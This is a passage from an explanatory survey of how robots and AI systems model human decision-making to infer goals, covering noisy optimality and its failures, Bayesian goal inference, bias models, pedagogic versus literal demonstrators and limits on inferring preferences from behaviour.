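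Real commuters do repeat such errors. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) studied a London Underground strike in February 2014 that forced many people to try new routes. Around one in 20 kept their new route after the strike (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, *The upside of London Tube strikes*, 2015). Under noisy optimality, the strike should have caused no lasting change, since the same routes were available before and after it. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, so at least part of the earlier error came from poor information rather than habit.

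Laidlaw and Dragan tested the assumption on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens. At each moment, a model had to predict a player's next action. The noisily optimal model did no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens, even though its designers knew the reward function. This was partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. Leaving those out improved the model's predictions, but behaviour cloning still did better. Repeated errors account for some of the remaining gap. The researchers show a player in each kitchen who returned to the same state several times in one session and kept making the same inferior move, while the model kept predicting a different one.

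Pauses are fairly easy to add. The simulated cook in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) has one parameter for the chance of doing nothing and another for stopping to think after a subtask, as well as the usual noise in its choice of actions. Habits are harder to add. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a robot could model a person as acting from habit with some probability and by the exponential formula otherwise. The designer then has to specify the habit. If it is a social norm that everyone shares, the model still learns nothing about this particular commuter from four days on route A. Laidlaw and Dragan's fix, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential formula to whole policies, so that earlier choices do affect later forecasts.

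People who are still learning break the assumption in another way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that noisy optimality models a failure to optimise, not learning or exploration. It therefore replaces the true reward in the formula with the person's current estimate of it, $\hat R_t$, and assumes that the total error of these estimates over $T$ steps grows more slowly than $T$, so the average error shrinks towards zero. That assumption might suit a new cook who quickly finds out when a soup is wrong, but it suits the London commuters less well, because someone who never tries the other line gets no evidence that it is faster.

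### Near-duplicate options

Suppose the designer lists route A three times because the commuter can cross the road at any of three places. Each version still has a value of −12. Although nothing has changed for the commuter, the total predicted probability of route A rises from 12% to 29%, and that of B falls from 88% to 71%.

Debreu's bus problem is hard to avoid in robotics, because a robot arm or a walking person can follow a continuous range of paths. Every path therefore has near-duplicates, and some have more than others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) notes that a path squeezing between two obstacles has few near-duplicates, while a path across open space has many. The plain formula therefore makes routes across open space more probable, even if the person doesn't prefer them.

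Their correction, called LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how much company it has:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $R(\xi)$ is its reward with β folded in, and $s(\xi, \xi')$ measures how similar it is to another trajectory $\xi'$. If the three versions of route A count as identical to each other and unlike anything else, the formula divides each one's weight by three, and the group returns to 12%. The method uses a sample of trajectories to set how quickly similarity falls with distance. At either extreme of this setting, where no trajectory resembles any other or all resemble each other equally, the correction disappears and the formula reduces to the plain one.

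Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 77 people recruited online, who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a path to the left and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the plain formula had predicted 23% for the second group, and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

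The plain formula was clearly wrong here. The evidence for LESS is weaker, because the second group had only 37 people, which leaves a fairly wide range of possible true rates. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

One drawback of LESS is that the designer has to choose the features that make two trajectories similar, and people may group trajectories differently. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and inferred each person's preferences using different random samples of the other paths the arm could have taken. With one demonstration at a time, the inferences varied less between samples under LESS than under the plain formula in two of the three tasks. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, they varied more under LESS. The experiment had no independent record of what people preferred,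 so it could not show which method was more accurate.

### Options the person never considered

A list can also be wrong because it includes options the person didn't have, or leaves out some that they did. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

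The same mistake may explain the commuter's choices. If they don't know that route B exists, they are choosing only between A and C, and the formula gives A a probability of 95%. The probability of taking A four days in a row is then 82%, rather than 1 in 5,000. Someone who seems to repeat an error can therefore be choosing normally among the options they know about, which fits the evidence about the distorted Underground map.

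To find out which mistakes matter most, the researchers simulated human demonstrations in four grid worlds, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points and some squares contained lava. The robot inferred the reward function twice, once using the person's real options and once using a wrong list of options, and acted on each result. The loss is the return the robot gave up by using the wrong list. Each row of the table averages 24 runs.

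| Robot's list, compared with the person's | Who had the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Both | 0.04 |
| Too long | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Both | −0.001 |
| Too long | Only the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Partly different | Only the robot's list | 2.06 |

When the best option was on both lists, the errors made almost no difference on average. The researchers prove part of this. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the lists turns a "too short" error into a "too long" one with exactly the opposite loss, so the two cancel if they are equally common, though an individual error can still do harm.

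In the severe case, the person lacks the best option and the robot's list also leaves out some of the poor options they did have. Only then can the robot infer the opposite of what the person wants. Most runs with both faults lost no points, but the average loss is high because a few lost many, one of them almost 25.

The mistake can look small and still lower the robot's score. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end. The robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected that path in favour of a long walk through lava, and it lost 0.67 points.

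The researchers suggest leaning towards a long list, which makes the severe case less likely. But under the plain formula, each near-duplicate added to the list shifts probability towards its group of similar options. A designer who follows this advice should add options that differ from those already listed, or correct for similarity as LESS does.

### One β for easy and hard decisions

The formula accounts for how much better one option is, but not for how easily a person can tell. A two-minute saving has the same effect whether the commuter can see both routes from the front door or would have to add up times on three train lines.

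Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two routes, one of which is two minutes faster. Half of these decisions are easy, with a β of 3, and half are hard, with a β of 0.2. The person picks the faster route almost every time when the decision is easy and 60% of the time when it is hard, or 80% overall. Fitting a single β to all their choices gives about 0.69, which predicts 80% for both kinds of decision. An AI using this model will prepare for too many mistakes on easy decisions and too few on hard ones.

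The obvious reply is to let β vary with the situation. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function of the state, so that the probability of a trajectory becomes

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, r(s)\Big)$$

This version has a serious flaw. Since β(s) only ever appears multiplied by the reward, a low β in some state is indistinguishable from a reward that matters less there. Suppose the commuter gets confused in a foggy park, and the designer halves β for every minute spent in it. Each minute in the park now costs half a point instead of one, so the model predicts that the commuter will favour routes through the park. To represent indecision at a particular place, the designer should apply β(s) to the values of the actions available there:

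$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta(s)\, Q(s,a))$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Lerner recognises that β(s) and the reward cannot be inferred separately from one person's behaviour, and proposes fitting the model to the behaviour of several people who share a goal but differ in skill. In a small grid world, the method seemed to recover the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly. Lerner did not manage to run the planned experiments on recordings of people playing Overcooked.

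Other evidence for letting skill vary by state is mixed. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates a skill level for each demonstrator, either overall or separately for each state. The separate estimates improved results in only one of four experiments, and the demonstrators in that experiment were simulated, with noise that varied by state. They made no difference in the two experiments with human demonstrators. A single skill level per person may therefore be enough when a task calls for only one skill.

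β can also depend on the question. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a person compares two trajectories, and β is a function of that pair, so the same teacher can be reliable about one part of a task and unreliable about another. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β for each answer. They work on the training of language models from people's preferences between two responses. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that the preference reflects a cognitive bias, such as sticking to a first impression. Then

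$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. A suspicious answer gets a β near 0 and has little influence on the learned reward.

They built training data in which the biased response won three comparisons out of four. A model trained on this data with β fixed at 1 answered 1.8% of test questions correctly, down from 42.4% before this training. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly. This is expected because a reward model can cancel out a lower β by making all its reward differences larger. With β set for each answer, accuracy rose to 67.6%.

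The method depends on how well the second model detects a bias. For the 21 biases that it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The biased preferences were also constructed rather than collected from people, and a quarter of them were correct. A low β makes the learner ignore a bad answer but provides no information about what the person would have preferred without the bias, so if everyone gave the biased answer, the learner would have little to learn from.

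### Why designers still use it

Noisy optimality remains in use partly because it needs little data. Ziebart and colleagues modelled a road network of over 300,000 segments using at most a few dozen weights, fitted to roughly 1,850 trips. Because the weights apply to kinds of road and turn, the model can give probabilities for streets that no driver in the data had used. The simulated cook in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* has a similar advantage over a clone. It chooses a task, such as putting an onion in the pot, and works towards it, so it behaves sensibly even in states that nobody recorded.

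Reward-based models also work fairly well when the person changes. Swamy and colleagues trained their driver models on one simulated driver and then tested them, without retraining, on drivers who behaved differently. The reward-based model generally transferred better than the neural network. However, some of the new drivers were slower, which made the robot's merge easier and hid prediction errors. The reward-based model had no β, because it assumed that the driver planned perfectly over a short horizon. The result therefore supports building a human model around a reward function, but does not directly support the exponential formula.

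Two theoretical arguments provide most of the support for the formula itself. One is the random-utility argument from economics, which derives the formula from Gumbel noise in the value of each option. According to the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling*, the noise must also be independent across options and have the same variance for all of them. The argument covers variation caused by day-to-day changes that the observer cannot see, such as rain or a heavy bag.

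Each of the main errors arises when one of the argument's conditions fails. Near-duplicate routes share their noise, because roadworks on one affect the others. The size of the noise differs between easy and hard decisions. A habit, or a mistaken belief about which line is faster, produces the same noise every morning, but the model draws new noise each time.

The maximum-entropy argument is about what an observer can justifiably conclude from certain averages alone, such as how many left turns drivers make. The resulting formula describes a population's average behaviour and doesn't require any individual driver to choose at random. If half the drivers always took one road and half always took another, the averages would be the same as if every driver picked between the two roads with equal probability.

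The argument leads to a model without memory only because the usual averages do not include repetition. If the observer also knows how often people take the same route two days running, and requires the model to match that figure, the same reasoning adds a weight for each repeat. With a weight of 3 points, the model would give route A a 73% chance on day five. The argument does not establish that this weight measures what the commuter wants.

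## Inferring goals with each kind of model

Goal inference uses a human model in reverse, to estimate goals from actions. The kitchen robot did a simple version of this when it saw a cook pick up a dish and raised its estimate of the probability that the cook wanted one bowl now.

### From a prior to a posterior

Bayesian goal inference has three steps:

1. List the goals the person might have, and give each a probability before looking at any behaviour. These probabilities are the prior.
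2. For each goal, use the human model to calculate the probability of the actions the person took. This is the goal's likelihood.
3. Multiply each goal's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. These are the posterior probabilities.

For a demonstration $D$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the posterior is

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_t \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\prod_t \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t, \theta')}$$

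The environment's randomness does not appear in the formula because the chance that an action leads to a particular state is the same under every goal and cancels out. For the same reason, an action changes the posterior only if the model makes it more likely under some goals than others.

A posterior over reward functions is more useful than a single best guess, because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. An assistant can use the posterior to avoid actions that would be disastrous under any goal still plausible, or to ask for a demonstration where the uncertainty matters most.

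The second step is the expensive one. Under noisy optimality, a program normally has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function before it can calculate a likelihood. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids most of this work by inferring the values of actions first. Given those values, the reward follows in one step:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

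Here $s'$ is the next state. In 100 random grid worlds, the method gave a 90% interval for the reward of each square, and these intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. An earlier fast method's intervals contained it only 52% of the time. However, the simulated demonstrators were noisily optimal, and the researchers supplied the β that had generated their behaviour. The result shows that the approximation works when the human model is right, but it is little evidence of how well the method works for people who behave differently.

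### What an imitation model lacks

An ordinary clone, $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$, doesn't take the goal as an input, so it gives each action the same probability under every goal. If a designer uses it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, the likelihoods cancel, and the posterior over goals equals the prior however much behaviour the robot observes.

Clones can be used to infer goals if the training data is labelled with each person's goal. For example, researchers could ask half of the cooks to serve one bowl as soon as possible and the other half to serve as many bowls as they can, then fit a separate clone to each group. Each clone gives the likelihood of a cook's actions under its group's goal. These likelihoods reflect habits, which noisy optimality leaves out. If cooks who want to serve many bowls pick up a nearby dish 70% of the time, the second clone will predict that, and the robot won't treat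 the movement as strong evidence against that goal.

The two clones still cover only two goals. If a new cook mainly wants to keep the kitchen clean, neither clone gives the probability of any action under that goal, and the formula divides all the probability between the other two. A noisily optimal model needs only a reward function for the new goal. To get both advantages, a designer can train one network that takes the reward function as an input, but must then rely on the network to generalise to reward functions that were not in its training data.

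### Three choices by a short-sighted person

A short-sighted person repeatedly chooses between a near option and a far one. They have one of two goals, and the robot starts by treating these as equally likely. The values are invented:

| | Near option | Far option |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Goal 2 | 3 | 1 |

The person never looks far enough to see the far option, so they take the near one under either goal, and their choices don't show which goal they have. A correct model gives the near option a probability of 1 under both goals, so the posterior stays at 50%.

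A robot that assumes noisy optimality with β = 1 calculates instead

$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{goal 1}) = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^3} \approx 0.12 \qquad P(\text{near} \mid \text{goal 2}) = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} \approx 0.88$$

Each near choice therefore multiplies the odds on goal 2 by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After three choices the odds are $e^6$, or about 403 to 1, and the robot gives goal 2 a probability of 99.75%.

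Log loss measures how bad this inference is. It is the negative log of the probability that the posterior gives to the true goal, so lower is better. If goal 1 is true, the robot's log loss is 6.0, compared with 0.69 if it had kept its prior. If goal 2 is true, its log loss is almost zero, but only by luck, and the average over the two cases is still 3.0. Watching for longer raises the average, because each further choice adds about 2 to the loss when goal 1 is true.

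### Biases as changes to one equation

With real people, it is hard to measure how wrong an inference is, because nobody has an independent record of their reward functions. Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore simulated biased people for *Human irrationality* and chose the reward functions themselves. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

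$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

In words, a state is worth what its best action brings on average, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different kinds of irrational planner:

| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
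| Maximum over actions | Noise | Usually picks the better action, as in noisy optimality |
| Probabilities of next states | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of actions are |
| Probabilities of next states | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad results |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than in proportion, and can weigh losses more heavily |
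| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Gives later rewards too little weight, or stops planning after a few steps |

Each bias had an adjustable strength. The first tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Each of three states gave a reward at one of four levels, making 64 possible goals. The researchers watched each simulated person for up to 30 steps and calculated the posterior exactly, so no error could come from approximation. Later tests used a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, and a driver merging into a lane with two slower cars.

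When the robot assumed noisy optimality for everyone, some of its inferences were so poor that keeping the prior would have been better. The damage from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. Part of this damage probably comes from the robot's assumed β of 10. In the example of the near and far options, this value would multiply the odds by $e^{20}$ at every choice, so a lower β would have made the robot less confident in its wrong inferences.

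The robot could often avoid most of this harm with a model that had the right type of bias and only a guess at its strength. It could do better than a robot that assumed noisy optimality even if its model confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting later rewards too steeply. This helps designers, because finding out that people are short-sighted in a task is easier than measuring how short-sighted they are. But each simulated person had only one bias, and real people may have several with opposing effects.

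### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

A robot with the correct model often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In the random environments, this happened for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. With 30 steps of behaviour, fairly strong optimism was the most informative.

Perfect planners with different goals often act the same way. On the icy grid, suppose one reward is worth 4 and the other is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner takes the long way round a hole to the large reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the route what the small one is worth. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the small reward when it is worth 1 and ignores it when it is worth 0.

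The driving test gave a similar result. The driver had one of four goals, which differed in how much weight they gave to keeping up speed. Without inference, the log loss was 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four goals, and watching this driver lowered the loss only to 1.38. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged between them when speed mattered little, but otherwise swerved off the road to overtake. Watching this driver lowered the loss to 0.69.

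Random mistakes can also reveal how much a person values something. Suppose a person values one action at θ and the other at zero. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, whether θ is 1 or 2. A noisily optimal person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1 and 88% of the time when θ is 2, so a robot can estimate θ from enough of their choices. The robot must already know β, though, because a person with β = 2 and θ = 1 also takes the action 88% of the time.

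*Human irrationality* suggests that people might be trained to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that their goals are easier to infer, but it did not test this on people. A robot needs a precise model of a bias to gain information from it, though a rough model is often enough to avoid the worst errors.

### Choosing β when the model may be wrong

Many designers will keep noisy optimality and adjust only β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting β too high does much more harm than setting it too low.

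Suppose the person makes a choice that is worse than the best option by an amount Δ, according to their true reward function $r^*$. Then

$$P(\text{choice} \mid r^*, \beta) \le e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

The likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as β rises. In the near and far example, Δ is 2 when goal 1 is true. At β = 3, one near choice changes the odds by a factor of $e^6$, as much as three near choices do at β = 1. Setting β too low does less harm. The robot treats good choices as weaker evidence than they are, so it stays uncertain for longer.

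(Ghosal and colleagues also state that if a person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a best fit at any β. This is not true in general, because a reward function that puts the options further apart makes the same choice even more likely.)

The effect of a wrong β also depends on the amount of data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* simulated gridworld demonstrators at four levels of skill, from random to nearly perfect, and tried each level as the robot's assumption. With one demonstration, the robot did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than it was. With 7 or 15 demonstrations, the results depended more closely on the assumed β. A designer with little data should therefore lean towards a low β.

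A better option is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave each simulated person four known reward functions and observed five responses to each. They fitted β to these responses, then used it to infer an unknown reward function. When the simulated people were noisily optimal, the fitted β did about as well as the true one.

The researchers then gave the simulated people biases that the robot didn't know about. Fitting β still helped with short-sighted people and with those who cared mainly about the best moment, but it made no difference with optimists. An optimist's fitted β varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to the next. Even with a fitted β, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the bias.

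With the near and far options, if the researchers test the short-sighted person equally often under each goal, the person picks the better option half the time. The fitted β is then 0, and the robot correctly learns nothing from the near choices. If they test the person only under goal 2, the person appears to choose perfectly, the fitted β is as high as the program allows, and the robot's next inference may be badly wrong. So the calibration tasks need to include goals under which the bias leads to a bad choice. Fitting β can stop the robot from trusting misleading behaviour, but it doesn't let the robot learn as much as a correct model of the bias would.

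Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved the inferences from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of question to ask, since it could ask for comparisons if it had estimated that demonstrations were unreliable.

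In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low (meaning the person's choices were noisier), even when the person was equally reliable at both. A noisy demonstrator can take many uninformative paths, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both of them useful. The drawback of calibration is that it requires giving people a goal and trusting them to pursue it, which is easy in a grid but difficult in someone's home.

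### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A designer may not know which bias to model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A robot that assumes noisy optimality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

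Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planning process with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function as inputs and produces a policy. They first trained the network on tasks with known reward functions until its policies matched the demonstrator's. For a new task, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched the new behaviour. This method infers goals using labelled data, and it assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in both sets of tasks.

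The labels matter because behaviour alone is not enough to tell a person's reward function apart from their way of planning. Someone who maximises a reward acts the same as someone who minimises its negative, and theorems show that the problem is general. In a second version without labels, Shah and colleagues assumed that the person was close to optimal and steered the network towards optimal planning.

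Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planning program with a neural approximation. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better than a learned planner, even one trained with the labels. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots would need something between pure learning and fixed assumptions. Three later methods combine the two by assuming what kind of limit people have and learning its details from behaviour.

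*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that a person follows a sensible planning procedure but stops early. The model infers this stopping point, called the inference budget, together with the person's goal. This takes little computation, according to the MIT EECS news article *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*. The researchers run a planning algorithm once and save its decision at every step, which gives them the predicted action for every possible budget. They then find the step that best matches what the person did.

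In the example, a budget of one step leads to the near option and a larger budget leads to the better one. Suppose half of all people have the small budget, and each person keeps the same budget throughout. Everyone then takes the near option three times under goal 2, and half of them do under goal 1. The posterior for goal 2 after three near choices is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, compared with 99.75% under noisy optimality. The second and third choices add no evidence about the goal, because a person who stopped early once will do so again.

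Jacob and colleagues tested their model on inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed noisy optimality in all three tasks. The inferred budgets rose with players' skill and the difficulty of the problem, which suggests that they measure something real.

**What people notice.** *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a person plans well but leaves some objects out of the plan. Including an object takes a little mental effort, so people tend to include those that matter for the task. Each person may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain things. A driver from southern California, for example, may pay too little attention to ice. The method infers the strength of these habits from the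 person's actions.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple driving grid and recovered their habits about ice and traffic cones fairly well. Habits about parked cars were harder to recover, because hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that most drivers had to notice it whatever their habits.

The researchers also tested whether a reward function could reproduce the effects of inattention. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a noisily optimal model that could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust β, the discount factor and the rate of random actions. The fitted model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also crossed one of two ice patches more often than the other, although the original driver had crossed both about equally often. No combination of these settings made up for the wrong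 assumption about what the driver had noticed.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested their method on ten traffic scenes from recordings by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The surrounding cars followed recorded human paths, but the drivers under study were programs that fitted the method's assumptions. The researchers also gave the method the correct reward function in all these tests, so it had to infer only attention, and inferring goals and attention together remains to be done.

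**How far ahead people look.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a road with traffic and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. The method learns one reward function and several policies that plan over different distances. Another network sets the weight of each policy in each state, so the modelled person can look further ahead in some situations than in others.

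The table compares it with behaviour cloning and with a standard method that assumes planning over the whole task. All figures come from recordings not used in training.

| Task and measure | Standard goal inference | State-dependent foresight | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian: most likely action correct | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Pedestrian: cross-entropy | 15.67 | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| Motorway: most likely action correct | 63% | 72% | 79% |
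| Motorway: cross-entropy | 4.42 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

State-dependent foresight predicted much better than the standard method, but cloning still predicted best. The cross-entropies also show overconfidence that the accuracies don't. Each task had five possible actions, so uniform guessing would have a cross-entropy of 1.61. The standard method scored far worse, which means it often gave almost no probability to what people did. In the pedestrian task, even state-dependent foresight had a cross-entropy barely better than uniform guessing, although its first guess was right 65% of the time. This overconfidence is especially harmful in goal inference, where the posterior multiplies these probabilities together.

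The better planning model changed the inferred goals much less than it changed the predictions. The reward functions from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the motorway. Correlations between two training runs of the same method were only slightly higher, at 0.80 to 0.85 in the pedestrian task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the motorway. The study cannot show which reward function was closer to what participants wanted.

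The learned rewards differed sensibly from the behaviour. In the pedestrian task, they favoured moving forward over standing still in every kind of situation the researchers examined, including those where participants mostly stood still. A clone would reproduce the waiting without showing that the person wanted to cross.

### People who act in order to teach

So far, the person has simply pursued a goal while the robot watched. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may instead choose actions that make their goal obvious. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal and pedagogic if they also try to teach the robot. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

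In one example, a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot concludes with 67% probability that grass is forbidden. The pedagogic robot is certain of it, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is a mistake if the person was literal and happened to take the pavement.

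Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds for every task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. From the highest payoff to the lowest, with ties possible, the four pairings rank as follows:

1. a teacher with a pedagogic robot
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a pedagogic robot

The proof compares each item on the list with the next. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with a teacher. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person would. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the pedagogic robot does no better with that person. A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

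Milli and Dragan tested the theory on recordings of 60 people moving through grids with three colours of tile, where each colour was either safe or penalised. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would watch them. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people varied in how much they taught, which reduces the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

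Estimating how pedagogic each person was did not help. The researchers explain that a human model can become better at predicting actions without becoming better at inferring goals. In an invented example, people with goal 1 choose A 60% of the time, and people with goal 2 choose B 60% of the time. One model gives both options 50% under either goal. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, but inferring the goal from it is no better than chance. Another model gives A 90% under goal 1 and B 90% under goal 2. Its cross-entropy is worse, at 0.98, yet the goal it rates most likely is correct 60% of the time. Milli and Dragan scored their robots by whether the top guess was correct. If a robot acts on the probabilities themselves, the second model's overconfidence is a disadvantage, as it is for cross-entropy.

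Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue for the pedagogic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A has to start at the side. Someone who wants B can start at the side or on top, and a literal person does each half the time.

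If the robot first gives A a probability of $b$ and the person places a block at the side, a literal robot's posterior for A is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When $b$ is below one third, this stays below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes B. A person who wants A cannot prevent this. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational one.

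A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wants B would start on top, since that move can only mean B, so it takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best strategy if two conditions hold. Every goal must have its own signalling actions, none of which is the best signal for another goal, and the person must lose nothing by signalling. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions on each side.

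The proof covers people who reason almost perfectly, and the researchers tested it by calculation, without participants. They answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pedagogic robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This benefit depends on how many people teach. Suppose 20% of people want A and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds B and satisfies 80% of people. The pedagogic robot satisfies everyone who teaches, but only 60% of literal people, because half of those who want B start at the side and get A. The pedagogic robot therefore satisfies more people overall here only if more than half of them teach.

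## What can be proved about goal inference from a wrong model

A robot can't recover both a person's goal and their way of pursuing it from behaviour alone, which is why Shah and colleagues needed labels or extra assumptions to learn how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how far this problem goes. They describe the way a person pursues a goal as a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's policy $\dot\pi$ if

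$$p(R) = \dot\pi$$

The robot in this setting already knows what the person would do in every state and how the environment works. Even so, for any policy $\dot\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\dot\pi$. One such planner returns $\dot\pi$ for every reward function.

Take the commuter who walks route A every day although route B is two minutes faster. Each of these pairs predicts that behaviour perfectly:

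| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes A whatever the reward | 0 for every route |
| Takes the route with the highest reward | 1 for A, 0 for the others |
| Takes the route with the lowest reward | −1 for A, 0 for the others |
| Takes A out of habit, but would otherwise pick the best route | −1 for each minute of walking |

Most people would find only the habit explanation reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate. A program can build degenerate pairs from any policy without learning anything about the person.

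Acting under this ignorance can be costly. Regret is the return a robot loses by not doing what is best under the true reward function. Whatever policy $\pi$ the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible:

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Suppose a robot must choose one of two routes for the commuter, and each route's reward could be anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other policy does better.

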